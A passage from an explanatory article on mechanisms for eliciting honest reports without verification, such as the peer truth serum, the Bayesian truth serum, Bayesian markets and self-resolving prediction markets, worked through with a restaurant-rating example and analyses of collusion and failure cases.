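In words, observing a signal must raise the probability of that signal by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other. If *R* equals the prior, the left side is her expected payment for reporting honestly and the right side is her expected payment for reporting *y*.

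With two possible answers, the condition holds whenever receiving a signal makes it more likely that a peer received the same one. With three it can fail, such as when one answer is an extreme version of another. Suppose that well-run restaurants serve poor meals 10% of the time and never serve awful ones, while badly run restaurants serve poor meals 30% of the time and awful ones 10%. As before, the restaurant is well run with probability 0.8. Having a poor meal then multiplies the probability that a peer had a poor meal by 1.33 and the probability that the peer had an awful one by 2.14, so a diner who had a poor meal would expect a higher reward for calling it awful.

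Collusion pays even better than under peer prediction. If both diners always say "bad", they earn 5 each, compared with an average of 1.25 for honesty. As these reports accumulate, "bad" becomes more common and the payment falls, but the colluders can switch to whichever answer is then rarer. With two answers, the rarer one never has a share above one half, so they always earn at least 2. (A later version for many tasks keeps the distribution private.)

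### What the principal has to know

When there are two possible answers and a diner is scored against one peer, each of these payments sets a threshold, like the 70-cent price of the diners' ticket. She does best to say "good" only if she thinks the probability of her peer saying "good" is above that threshold. The threshold is 0.50 under output agreement, 0.725 under peer prediction with the quadratic rule, and 0.80 under the peer truth serum. As with the ticket, any threshold between 0.60 and 0.85 makes honesty an equilibrium. The principal can therefore be somewhat wrong about the prior, though Faltings notes that tolerating larger errors soon requires very large payments.

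The peer truth serum also allows respondents to draw different conclusions from the same experience, as long as they start from the same prior and everyone satisfies the self-predicting condition. Faltings and colleagues claim this as its main advantage. Suppose a diner considers her bad meal a fluke and still gives the other diner a 75% chance of a good one. Under peer prediction, she expects 0.605 from saying "good" and 0.58 from saying "bad", so she lies. Under the peer truth serum, she expects 0.94 from "good" and 1.25 from "bad", so she tells the truth.

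Miller and colleagues propose estimating the prior from past ratings. A site could count how many of its products received good ratings from about 10% of raters, how many from about 20%, and so on. In their example, the resulting prior gives a new product's first rating a 50% chance of being good, and if it is good, the next has a 59% chance. Witkowski and Parkes object that if people rated honestly in the past without the mechanism, the site does not need it, and if they did not, the site cannot estimate the right prior from their ratings. The objection is weaker if the site can pay a few trusted reviewers to produce the first ratings, but that would not make all later raters share the resulting prior.

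Respondents may also know something about their peers that the principal does not. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. She may adjust her report to bring the principal's forecast of their ratings closer to her own. They suggest asking her for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view. Faltings writes that nobody has used peer prediction in practice, because the principal would have to know the respondents' beliefs after each signal, and these would have to be the same for everyone.

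The peer truth serum can start with a wrong distribution and still end up with the right one. If the published share of good meals starts at 0.50, every match pays the same amount, 2, as in output agreement, and even a diner who ate badly says "good". These false reports raise the published share toward the 0.80 that the diners expect, and once it passes 0.60, honesty becomes an equilibrium. Jurca and Faltings call such reports *helpful* and prove that the published distribution converges to the true one. Faltings and colleagues add the condition that whenever the respondents disagree with a published share, the truth must lie on their side of it. If the respondents are wrong, they will push the distribution away from the truth. Even when the method works, it is slower than an honest poll, because the principal learns nothing about anyone's meal while everyone gives the same answer.

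### Asking before and after the meal

Jurca and Faltings also prove that if respondents report only their signals, no payment can make honesty a strict equilibrium for every possible prior. A diner who ate badly in our restaurant believes the other diner has a 60% chance of a good meal. If the restaurant were well run with probability 0.23 instead of 0.80, a diner who ate well would also put that chance at 60%. Because these two diners hold the same belief, any given report has the same expected payment for both, so the principal cannot make "bad" the strictly better report for the first and "good" for the second.

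Witkowski and Parkes get around this by asking each respondent for two forecasts. A travel site could ask a guest, when she books and again after her stay, how likely another guest is to like the hotel. If her second forecast is higher than her first, the site infers that she had a good experience, and if it is lower, a bad one. The site then scores both forecasts against a peer's experience, which it infers in the same way.

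Our diner would forecast 0.80 before her meal and 0.60 after a bad one. With quadratic scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, her two scores add up to 1.80 if the other diner's forecast rose and 1.00 if it fell. She cannot influence the other diner's forecasts, so she does best to report her true belief both times. Witkowski and Parkes prove that a good experience raises a person's forecast and a bad one lowers it, provided the person thinks that the product could be of higher or lower quality and that either quality can produce both good and bad experiences. The diners can therefore have completely different priors, and neither they nor the principal need to know anyone else's.

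This freedom requires the principal to reach respondents before they have the experience they will report on, which is impossible for a site that people visit only to complain. Respondents must also state probabilities twice, although a site could present these as points on a scale from 0 to 10. Finally, the method is known to work only for two signals. With more, each respondent would have to forecast a whole distribution, and whether the method extends to that case is an open question.

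A simpler variant replaces the second forecast with "good" or "bad". The principal multiplies the first forecast by 1 − 2*δ*, adds 2*δ* if the respondent says "good", and scores the result. With *δ* = 0.2, a first forecast of 0.80 becomes 0.88 or 0.48. The diner who ate badly believes 0.60, which is closer to 0.48, so she says "bad". But with *δ* = 0.4, the two results are 0.96 and 0.16, and she does better by saying "good". To be safe, *δ* must be no larger than the difference between a respondent's beliefs after a good and a bad experience, which is 0.25 for our diners. The principal doesn't need to know anyone's prior, but he needs a lower limit on this difference that holds for every respondent.

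Asking twice does not prevent collusion either. Two diners who submit both forecasts honestly earn 1.69 each on average, but they earn almost 2 each if they agree to forecast 0.99 before every meal and 1 after it.

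## How does the Bayesian truth serum work?

A principal who cannot question respondents before an experience can still ask them afterward how they expect one another to answer. Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this idea in the *Bayesian truth serum*, which he published in *Science* in 2004. Each respondent gives an *information report*, which is her own answer to a multiple-choice question, and a *prediction report*, which is her forecast of the share of respondents who will give each answer. An answer scores high if it is more common than respondents collectively predicted.

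The forecasts replace the prior that the principal must know in peer prediction. Honest diners who ate well forecast that 85% of reports will be "good", and honest diners who ate badly forecast 60%. If *q* is the share of "good" reports they all expected before eating, then *q* = 0.85*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.80. The principal doesn't need to solve this equation, because the score uses the forecasts directly.

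### The score

Suppose a respondent gives answer *k* and forecasts a share *f*(*j*) for each possible answer *j*. Let *x*(*j*) be the share of respondents who actually give answer *j*, and let *y*(*j*) be the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for it. (The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.) Her score is

ln[*x*(*k*)/*y*(*k*)] + *w* Σ *x*(*j*) ln[*f*(*j*)/*x*(*j*)]

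The first term is the *information score*. It is positive if her answer is more common than forecast ("surprisingly common") and negative if it is less common. The sum in the second term is the *prediction score*, which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. It is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule, so she does best by forecasting the shares she expects. The principal chooses the weight *w*, which can be any positive number. *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) sets it to 1.

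In a large crowd, a respondent's forecast barely affects the geometric mean of the forecasts, and her answer barely affects the share of people who give each answer. She can therefore choose her forecast to maximize the prediction score and, separately, her answer to maximize the information score.

### Why a minority expects to be surprisingly common

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the information score with a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated the deductions on their tax return. People who have ("rule benders") give higher estimates of how common this is than people who haven't ("sticklers"), and both groups know about this difference. A rule bender thinks her own forecast is the best one available, and she expects the sticklers' lower forecasts to pull the average below it. She therefore expects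 "yes" to be more common than the average forecast, even if she thinks rule benders are a minority. By the same reasoning, a stickler expects "no" to be more common than forecast, even if she thinks most people are rule benders.

Our diner who ate badly thinks that only 40% of the others did too. But she expects their average forecast of bad meals to be only 25%, because many of them will have eaten well. A diner who ate well expects 85% of the others to have eaten well too, and expects their average forecast of good meals to be 81%.

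Only one of the two answers can turn out to be surprisingly common. If the restaurant is well run, 90% of the diners eat well and forecast 0.15 for "bad", while the other 10% forecast 0.40. The geometric mean is 0.15⁰·⁹ × 0.40⁰·¹ = 0.165. Since only 10% of reports are "bad", that answer has an information score of ln(0.10/0.165) = −0.50. The other scores follow in the same way:

| | Actual share | Geometric mean forecast | Information score |
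|---|---|---|---|
| Well run, "good" | 0.90 | 0.821 | 0.09 |
| Well run, "bad" | 0.10 | 0.165 | −0.50 |
| Badly run, "good" | 0.40 | 0.690 | −0.54 |
| Badly run, "bad" | 0.60 | 0.270 | 0.80 |

A diner who ate badly believes there is a 0.4 chance that the restaurant is well run. Her expected score is therefore 0.4 × (−0.50) + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.28 if she answers "bad" and 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × (−0.54) = −0.29 if she answers "good". A diner who ate well expects 0.03 from answering "good" and −0.37 from answering "bad". Both diners therefore expect to score higher by answering honestly.

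An honest answer can still score badly, as when a diner truthfully reports a bad meal at a well-run restaurant. Weaver and Prelec compare this to an exam, where two candidates with different answers cannot both be right, but each does best by writing the answer she believes.

The method requires people to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who agreed gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than students who refused. Psychologists first interpreted such results as a bias, the false-consensus effect, but Dawes argued in 1989 that it is rational to learn something from a sample of one, even when that one is yourself.

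### Why a lone lie does not pay

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium works for any number of answers. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, present Prelec's argument as follows. Let *W* be the state of the world, which determines how common each signal is. In our example, *W* is whether the restaurant is well run. Suppose everyone else is honest, and pick one of them at random as the respondent's peer, with signal *s*. If the respondent reports *r*, her expected information score is the expected value of

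ln[*P*(*r*|*W*)/*P*(*r*|*s*)]

The numerator is the share of a very large crowd that reports *r*, and the denominator is the peer's forecast of that share. The rest takes four steps:

1. Once *W* is known, the peer's signal reveals nothing more about anyone else's, so *P*(*r*|*W*) = *P*(*r*|*W*, *s*).
2. By Bayes' rule, *P*(*r*|*W*, *s*)/*P*(*r*|*s*) = *P*(*W*|*r*, *s*)/*P*(*W*|*s*).
3. The respondent cannot influence *P*(*W*|*s*). What remains is ln *P*(*W*|*r*, *s*), the logarithmic score of a forecast of *W* by someone who received signal *r* and also knows *s*.
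4. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so she does best if this forecast matches what she herself would believe on learning *s*. Reporting her own signal makes it match.

A diner's report is in effect a forecast of whether the restaurant is well run. Reporting "bad" counts as forecasting a 0.60 chance that it is well run if the peer ate well and a 0.10 chance if the peer ate badly, which is what a diner who ate badly would believe in each case. Reporting "good" counts as forecasting chances of 0.95 and 0.60, both higher than she believes.

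A related theorem gives the whole score when everyone is honest and *w* = 1. Prelec shows that each respondent then earns the logarithm of the probability she gives to the true state, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. At a well-run restaurant, diners who ate well earn 0.08 and those who ate badly earn −0.73. The difference, 0.81, is ln 0.9 − ln 0.4. (The principal can therefore use the scores to rank respondents.)

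### Why no other equilibrium has a higher information score

To compare honesty with other equilibria, Kong and Schoenebeck use *conditional mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another to someone who already knows a third. For variables *X*, *Y* and *Z*, it is

*I*(*X*; *Y*|*Z*) = expected value of ln[*P*(*Y*|*X*, *Z*)/*P*(*Y*|*Z*)]

This is the average gain in logarithmic score for a forecaster of *Y* who knows *Z* and then learns *X*. It is never negative, because a forecaster who uses *X* properly cannot do worse on average, and it is zero if *X* adds no information about *Y* beyond *Z*.

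The ratio in step 2 has the same form, so the average information score of honest respondents is *I*(*S*; *W*|*s*), where *S* is the respondent's own signal. It measures how much someone who already knows about one diner's meal learns about the restaurant from another diner's meal. For our diners, it is 0.8 × 0.028 + 0.2 × 0.277 = 0.078.

The *data-processing inequality* states that altering a signal without new information cannot increase what it reveals about anything else. If a respondent derives her report *R* from her signal *S*, perhaps with the help of a coin toss, then

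*I*(*R*; *W*|*s*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *W*|*s*)

To see why, imagine a forecaster who learns both the signal *S* and the report *R*. She learns nothing about *W* from the report that she did not learn from the signal, so she gains *I*(*S*; *W*|*s*). She could not have gained more from the report alone, because she would have had less information. For example, if every diner calls half of her bad meals good, and everyone knows this and forecasts accordingly, the average information score falls from 0.078 to 0.032.

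The general result uses the inequality twice. In any equilibrium, respondents forecast the reports they expect, because the prediction score rewards this. The average information score is then the mutual information between one report and the distribution of all reports, given a peer's signal. In a very large crowd, *W* determines this distribution, so the distribution cannot carry more information about a report than *W* does, and a report cannot carry more information about *W* than the signal behind it. So no equilibrium has a higher average information score than honesty.

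Faltings uses the same inequality to show that a single respondent should be honest, and sets her expected score equal to the mutual information whatever she reports. That equality fails if she alone lies, because the crowd's forecasts don't account for her lie. If only one diner swaps "good" and "bad", her reports are as informative as honest ones, with mutual information of 0.078, but her average information score is −0.36. The conclusion that she should be honest still holds, because a mismatch between her reports and the crowd's forecasts can only lower her score below the mutual information.

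### What fails without the assumptions

The proof uses the size of the crowd when it treats the share of "bad" reports as a fixed consequence of how the restaurant is run. In a group of three, a diner who ate badly faces a 42% chance that neither of the others did. If the principal leaves her own answer out of the count, "bad" then has a share of zero and a score of minus infinity. Weaver and Prelec state that honesty is optimal on average even in very small groups, but Faltings cites a counterexample by Witkowski and Parkes, in which the mechanism is truthful only once there are enough reports. (Later versions change the score so that three respondents are enough.)

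A respondent who does not share the others' prior may expect them to overestimate how common her answer is. Suppose that the other diners gave the restaurant only a 0.2 chance of being well run before they ate, and that our diner knows this but still starts from 0.8. Depending on their own meals, the others will forecast 42% or 58% "bad" reports. After a bad meal she expects only 40%, so she thinks "bad" will be rarer than any of them forecast. She expects to score −0.49 by saying "bad" and 0.08 by saying "good". This worry is realistic, as Lehmann points to published survey data in which respondents often have very different priors. He adds that the forecasts could easily be used to check whether priors agree, but that no study has reported doing so.

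The third assumption is that signals are conditionally independent, which means that, given how the restaurant is run, each meal is a separate draw with the same odds for everyone. Couples who share a dish do little harm in a large crowd, because a randomly chosen peer is almost always a stranger. A group with its own source of experience does more harm. Suppose a few vegetarians know that a separate cook prepares their food. A vegetarian who ate badly has learned nothing about the other meals, so she still gives the restaurant a 0.8 chance of being well run. She expects a score of −0.24 from saying "bad" and −0.04 from saying "good", so she does better to lie.

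Finally, the proof assumes that everyone with the same signal has the same belief. Faltings and colleagues write that they know of no situation where this is reasonable, and Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the forecasts of like-minded people vary considerably in practice. The diner who considers her bad meal a fluke, and still gives another diner a 75% chance of a good one, tells the truth under the peer truth serum. Under the Bayesian truth serum, she expects to score −0.11 for answering "bad" and −0.10 for answering "good", so she has a slight reason to lie.

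Her case also shows a gap in the argument about rule benders and sticklers. She expects 25% of reports to be "bad" and the average forecast to be about 21%, so she still expects her true answer to be surprisingly common. But because the score is logarithmic, her score for that answer drops sharply if the restaurant is well run and few people share it. Given the odds she assigns, this outweighs the larger reward if the restaurant is badly run.

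### Can respondents gain by colluding?

Two surveys disagree about how well the Bayesian truth serum resists collusion. Faltings lists it among the mechanisms that avoid uninformative equilibria, and writes that its scores add up to zero, which creates competition that counteracts collusion. Lehmann writes that respondents can collude to earn higher rewards. Which survey is closer to the truth depends on the forecast weight and on who colludes.

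The scores add up to zero only if *w* = 1. The average information score is Σ *x*(*k*) ln[*x*(*k*)/*y*(*k*)]. The average prediction score is Σ *x*(*k*) ln[*y*(*k*)/*x*(*k*)], because averaging the logarithms of everyone's forecasts gives ln *y*(*k*). These two sums cancel, whatever people report. With *w* = 1, the respondents as a group therefore cannot gain money by colluding, as in peer prediction with payments that add up to zero.

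If all diners say "good" and forecast that everyone will, the actual share equals the forecast and each earns zero. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on how the principal scores an answer that nobody else gives or forecasts, since the formula then divides zero by zero. If he gives such an answer an information score of zero, no one can gain by dissenting, so the agreement is an equilibrium, though not a strict one.

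With *w* = 1, the diners may well prefer this agreement to honesty. Honest answers also earn zero on average, but they require attention and their scores range from −1.08 to 0.72. The mechanism does reward individual effort, because a diner who stops being attentive while the others stay honest can expect a score of about −0.14 instead of zero.

A lower forecast weight breaks this tie. The average total score is (1 − *w*) times the average information score, so with *w* = 0.5 honest diners earn 0.039 on average, while those who all say "good" still earn zero. By the proof above, no equilibrium then pays more on average than honesty, but the principal has to fund the payments. With *w* above 1, honest diners would earn less on average than those who all say "good".

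Even with a low weight, some dishonest equilibria pay as much as honesty. Suppose every diner says "good" after a bad meal and "bad" after a good one, and swaps the labels in her forecast too. The formula compares shares with forecasts and takes no account of what the words mean, so each diner earns exactly what she would have earned by being honest. Swapping labels is a strict equilibrium for the same reason that honesty is. Prelec therefore calls honesty the unique strict equilibrium only "modulo permutations", meaning apart from such relabelings. With three possible answers, there are five dishonest relabelings. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, consider them unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination. Relabeling also takes as much attention as honesty and pays no more,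 so a group has little reason to organize it.

A smaller group can do better, because when scores add up to zero, some respondents can gain at the expense of others. Suppose that one diner in five belongs to a ring whose members say "bad" without tasting anything, while the rest answer honestly. The ring raises the share of "bad" reports to 28% if the restaurant is well run and to 68% if it is badly run. The honest diners don't know about the ring, so their forecasts don't allow for it, and "bad" is surprisingly common either way. If *w* = 1 and the ring's members forecast 36% "bad" reports, the average they expect, each member earns 0.42 on average, while each honest diner loses 0.10.

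## What works with few respondents and one question?

The Bayesian truth serum needs a large crowd. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that it can reward lying when there are only three respondents. To score a respondent in a small group, Prelec's formula leaves out each of the others in turn and adds one imaginary report of each kind to those that remain, so that no share is zero. With three diners, that leaves one real report and two imaginary ones. If the remaining diner ate well, the share of "good" reports is 2/3 and her forecast of it is 0.85. If she ate badly, the share is 1/3 and her forecast is 0.60. "Good" is therefore always rarer than forecast and "bad" always more common, so even a diner who ate well expects an average information score of 0.76 for saying "bad" and −0.29 for saying "good". The number of respondents needed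 to prevent this depends on the prior, which the principal does not know.

### Shifting someone else's forecast

Witkowski and Parkes's *robust Bayesian truth serum* asks the same two questions but works for any group of three or more, as long as there are only two possible answers. To score a respondent, the principal does the following:

1. He picks two others, a reference and a peer.
2. He takes the reference's forecast *y* of the share of "good" reports. He raises it by *δ* if the respondent said "good" and lowers it by *δ* if she said "bad", where *δ* is the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*.
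3. He scores the shifted forecast against the peer's answer, using the quadratic rule scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. He adds the score of the respondent's own forecast against the same answer.

Suppose the reference ate well and forecasts 0.85. The shifted forecast is 1.00 if the respondent says "good" and 0.70 if she says "bad". If she knew that the reference had eaten well, she would put the probability of a good meal for the peer at 0.70 after a bad meal of her own and at 0.88 after a good one. Since 0.70 matches the forecast for "bad" and 0.88 is closer to the forecast for "good", she does best to answer honestly. If the reference ate badly and forecasts 0.60, the shifted forecast is 1.00 for "good" and 0.20 for "bad". A respondent who knew that the reference had eaten badly would put the probability at 0.45 after a bad meal and at 0.70 after a good one, so the honest answer again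 gives the closer forecast.

The respondent does not see the reference's forecast, but she doesn't need to, because honesty is best in both cases. Her expected scores from step 3 are:

| | Ate well | Ate badly |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "good" | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Reports "bad" | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The general proof relies on the reference's forecast always lying between the two beliefs the respondent might hold if she knew the reference's signal. Her belief would be above the forecast if her own meal was good and below it if the meal was bad. When the principal moves the forecast by the same distance in either direction, the move that matches an honest report always leaves it closer to her belief. Under the quadratic rule, the closer forecast always has the higher expected score, which is not true under the logarithmic rule.

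No respondent can earn less than 0 or more than 2, so nobody owes the principal money. He can also score respondents in groups of three as they arrive and publish their answers while the poll is still running, whereas the original method requires him to hold everything back until the poll ends.

The respondents must still share a prior. Suppose again that the other diners gave the restaurant only a 0.2 chance of being well run, while ours gave it 0.8. The reference then forecasts 0.58 or 0.42, depending on the reference's own meal. After a bad meal, our diner would believe 0.70 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. In both cases the upward shift ends closer to her belief than the downward shift does, so she says "good" even though her meal was bad.

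Respondents can also earn more by colluding. Three diners who always say "good" and forecast that everyone will do so earn 2 each, while honest diners average 1.68. With four or more respondents, Witkowski and Parkes suggest fixing a total budget, leaving out one respondent at random and giving her whatever the others don't earn. The group then receives the same total whatever it reports, so no equilibrium pays more than honesty, although agreeing to always say "good" pays just as much.

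### More than two answers

With three possible answers, "up" and "down" no longer cover the options. *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) reports that Radanovic and Faltings extended the robust version to any number of answers in 2013, but had to assume that a respondent thinks a peer is more likely to have received a given signal if she received it herself than if she received any other. The earlier example of poor and awful meals violates this condition. A diner who had a poor meal gives a peer a 19% chance of a poor meal, but a diner who had an awful one knows that the restaurant is badly run and puts that chance at 30%.

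Zhang and Chen's own mechanism, *knowledge-free peer prediction*, avoids this assumption by showing each respondent another's answer. In the first round, everyone reports a signal. In the second, each respondent sees one other person's report and forecasts the reports of everyone else. Her reward is the score of her own forecast plus the score of the forecast made by the person who saw her report.

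Suppose Ben sees Ana's report and then forecasts Clara's. Ben ate well and Ana ate badly. If Ana says "bad", Ben puts the chance that Clara had a good meal at 0.70, and if Ana says "good", he puts it at 0.88. Ana would also put it at 0.70 if she knew Ben had eaten well, so lying would worsen Ben's forecast and lower her pay. Ben works out what Ana's report implies, which the principal had to do in the original peer prediction method.

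Honesty is a strict equilibrium if the signals satisfy *second-order stochastic relevance*, which means that Ben must sometimes be able to learn something about Clara's signal from Ana's that he could not learn from his own. The condition would fail if well-run kitchens never served a bad meal and badly run ones never served a good meal. Ben could then predict Clara's signal with certainty from his own meal, so nothing Ana said would change his forecast. The signals do not have to be conditionally independent, and different respondents can have different kinds of signals, as long as everyone shares the same prior about how the signals are related. But if everyone always says "good", every forecast is perfect and everyone earns the highest possible score.

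### Source, target and expert

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, keep the idea of improving another person's forecast but change the payments so that lazy agreement earns less than honesty. Ana is now the *expert*. Ben and Clara each report a signal, and then the principal chooses at random which of them is the *source* and which the *target*. The expert forecasts the target's report, sees the source's report, and forecasts the target's report again. Let *Q*(*t*) be the probability that her first forecast gave to the target's actual report *t*, and *Q*⁺(*t*) the probability that her second forecast gave to it. The payments are

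- expert: ln *Q*(*t*) + ln *Q*⁺(*t*)
- source: ln *Q*⁺(*t*) − 3 ln *Q*(*t*)
- target: 0

The expert does best to forecast honestly both times, because the logarithmic rule is proper. The source cannot influence the first forecast, so she maximizes her pay by reporting honestly, which makes the second as accurate as possible. The target has nothing to gain from honesty, but when they report, neither Ben nor Clara knows who will be the target.

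The factor of 3 makes the payments add up to 2[ln *Q*⁺(*t*) − ln *Q*(*t*)], twice the improvement in the forecast. If the principal subtracted ln *Q*(*t*) only once, the total would be 2 ln *Q*⁺(*t*), which is highest when everyone gives the same predictable answer. With the factor of 3, the group earns zero in that case because the forecast cannot improve. An honest group's average total is twice the conditional mutual information between the source's and the target's signals, given the expert's. By the data-processing inequality, no other equilibrium pays the group more, and only relabelings of the answers pay as much. An earlier mechanism by Kong and Schoenebeck gave a similar guarantee but needed six respondents.

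Our three diners, if honest, would together earn only 0.034 from this on average, because a second diner's meal adds little to what the expert can predict about a third. Within that total, the expert loses 0.93 on average and the source gains 0.96. The principal can even out these amounts by having each person play every role, and can multiply all the payments to make attention worthwhile.

The respondents need not be alike. In Schoenebeck and Yu's example, three friends judge who won a political debate, and each cares about a different pair of qualities, such as argument and presentation. Their opinions differ systematically, but each opinion still helps predict the others.

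The guarantee compares honesty only with other equilibria, so it doesn't cover friends who share their winnings. Suppose all three know in advance that the target will say "good", and the expert first puts the probability of that answer at 1% and then at 99%. She loses 4.6 but the source gains 13.8, so the group takes 9.2 from the principal.

Schoenebeck and Yu's second version pays the target ln *Q*⁺(*t*) − ln *Q*(*t*) instead, so she gains when the source's report makes her answer look more likely. By Bayes' rule, this equals how much her answer would improve a forecast of the source's report, which is why she should be honest. The information score of the Bayesian truth serum has the same form. The crowd's reports act as the source, a peer's forecast is the first forecast, and the actual share of each answer replaces the second. Schoenebeck and Yu's version works only with the logarithmic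 rule. In a counterexample with the quadratic rule, a respondent averages 0.0990 by misreporting one of her three signals and 0.0878 by being honest.

Both versions require the expert to answer twice, with the source's report in between. To avoid the wait, the principal can pick an answer at random, ask the expert for her forecast supposing the source gave that answer, and pay for the forecast only if the source did. A machine-learning program could also replace the expert.

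### Bets instead of forecasts

Many people find it hard to forecast a distribution of answers, and few could calculate their pay from a logarithm. Baillon (2017), in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, asks them to decide on a bet instead. The bet resembles the 70-cent ticket that separated our two diners at the start, but the principal does not need to know which price to set:

1. Everyone answers "yes" or "no".
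2. The principal draws a price between 0 and 1 at random.
3. Those who said "yes" may buy an asset at this price, and those who said "no" may sell it. The asset is worth the share of "yes" answers.
4. The principal sells to the buyers only if most of the "no" group wants to sell, and buys from the sellers only if most of the "yes" group wants to buy.

If the question is whether the meal was good, a diner who ate well expects the asset to be worth 0.85, and one who ate badly expects 0.60, so trades happen only at prices between those two values. An honest diner of either kind expects to earn 0.25²/2 = 0.031. If the diner who ate badly says "yes", she can only buy, and she would buy only below 0.60, where nobody is selling, so she earns nothing. If everyone says "yes", there are no sellers and nobody earns anything.

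The proof assumes a large crowd, but Baillon adapts the market for as few as four people. Each person bets on the other three's answers, and the principal cancels the bet if those three agree. In both versions, all respondents must act at the same time, because later respondents could otherwise infer the asset's value from the numbers of buyers and sellers.

Respondents earn most, on average, by answering honestly if everyone who would truthfully say "yes" expects more "yes" answers than anyone who would truthfully say "no" does. Baillon warns that this condition can fail when the population includes both experts and non-experts. Suppose a regular customer knows that the restaurant is well run. Even after a bad meal, she expects 90% of the others to say "yes", so she wants to buy, which requires saying "yes" herself. She expects to earn 0.044 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. The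 market also handles only two answers at a time. With *k* possible answers, the principal can divide a large sample into *k* − 1 groups and ask each group about a different answer.

*Peer betting* uses the same asset but fixes the price. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, by Peker, Baillon and Sophie van der Zee, sets it at the share of "yes" answers that people expect before they learn anything. For our diners this is 0.80. The diner who ate well buys and expects to gain 0.05, while the one who ate badly sells and expects to gain 0.20. A diner who ignored her food expects to gain nothing from either trade. Attention is therefore worth 0.08 on average, and a diner will make the effort if it costs her less than that. But the principal must know the expected share fairly well. At a price of 0.50, both diners would buy, and the principal would learn nothing about their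 meals.

Baillon and Xu remove the price with *top-flop betting*. For example, a call center picks one of its employees at random, and each customer bets on whether the person who took her call has a higher or lower share of satisfied customers than that employee. Before the call, both outcomes are equally likely, so a good experience makes "higher" more likely and a bad one makes "lower" more likely. Both bets pay the same prize, so even someone who dislikes risk picks the more likely one. According to Lehmann, respondents don't need to share a prior or form the same beliefs after the same experience. The bet can fail if a customer already knew that her employee was among the best, because she may still bet "higher" after a bad call.

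*Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) builds on Bayesian markets to combine people's information about events that will never resolve. Lehmann notes that its method offers each respondent an individual price.

### Choice matching

Cvitanić and colleagues proposed *choice matching* in 2019 as a more intuitive relative of the Bayesian truth serum. As Lehmann describes it, each respondent answers the question of interest and a second question that the principal can score. Her pay is a weighted sum of her own score on the second question and the average score of the others who gave the same answer as she did to the first. She should therefore give the first answer whose group she expects to do best on the second question.

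Suppose the second question asks our diners to forecast a randomly chosen diner's report. If the others are honest, those who said "good" forecast 0.85 and those who said "bad" forecast 0.60. A diner who ate badly thinks 0.60 is the better forecast, so she says "bad". Under the quadratic rule, her expected group scores equal her expected payments in peer prediction. The principal no longer needs the prior, because the respondents' forecasts replace his calculation.

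This works only if people expect those who share their answer to the first question to resemble them on the second. Zawojska and Krawczyk found that this can be difficult to achieve. They asked residents of Warsaw what they would pay for new solar panels in the city, then had them divide 1,000 zloty between themselves and reforestation. Each person's actual donation depended on their own choice and on the choices of people who had stated a similar value for the panels. In a survey, only 54% of participants expected people who valued the panels more to give more for trees, and 25% expected them to give less. Someone who sees no connection has no reason to prefer being grouped with people who value the panels as she does. And if she wants to give generously but expects supporters of solar power to give little, she has a reason to understate her support.

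Lehmann also points out that a respondent in the Warsaw design who wanted to maximize donations could pose as an opponent of the panels, give generously, and raise the average donation in a group that would otherwise have given little. Compared with an unpaid control group, respondents under choice matching stated higher values for the panels and reported understanding the task less well. Nobody can tell which group was more honest, because there was no way to observe what the panels were really worth to them.

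### Markets that settle on their last forecast

All the mechanisms so far collect answers and leave it to the principal to combine them. In a *self-resolving prediction market*, which Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed, the respondents combine the information themselves. They arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, and give their own probability for a yes-or-no question. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last *k* respondents receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns

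*r* ln(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′)]

where *q* is her forecast, *q*′ is the one before it, and *r* is the last forecast in the market. She earns money if she moves the market closer to where it ends. If everyone just repeats the current forecast, nobody earns anything.

The last respondent has seen the most evidence, so her forecast can be used in place of the truth. But she has also seen the earlier forecasts, which gives earlier respondents an incentive to mislead her. Suppose our diners forecast whether the restaurant is well run, starting from 0.80. A diner who had a good meal should raise this to 0.90. If only one more diner follows, she earns 0.037 on average by being honest. If she instead lowers the forecast to 0.40, as though she had had a bad meal, the next diner believes her and forecasts only 0.53 on average, so she earns 0.16 by lying. If two more diners follow,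 their meals correct more of the error. The last forecast then averages 0.62, and she loses 0.008 by lying.

The flat fee removes this temptation for respondents who are too close to the end. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium for the others if *k* is large enough, and give a formula that covers every possible market price. For our diners it calls for 23 later respondents, so the guarantee requires a much larger group than the other mechanisms in this section need. The principal must also know a lower limit on how informative each person's signal is.

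The proof assumes a common prior, signals that are independent once the true answer is known, and later respondents who have signals of their own. If later respondents skip the meal and copy the current forecast, the diner who ate well earns 0.037 by saying 0.90 and 0.38 by saying 0.40, because no one will correct her forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues leave for future work the case in which getting information takes effort.

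## What can no mechanism of this kind achieve?

The mechanisms described so far share two weaknesses. Respondents can usually settle on reports that have nothing to do with the question, and honesty is a strict equilibrium only under some assumption about what they know. Waggoner and Chen prove that almost every possible design has the first weakness and every design has the second.

### Why respondents can always ignore the question

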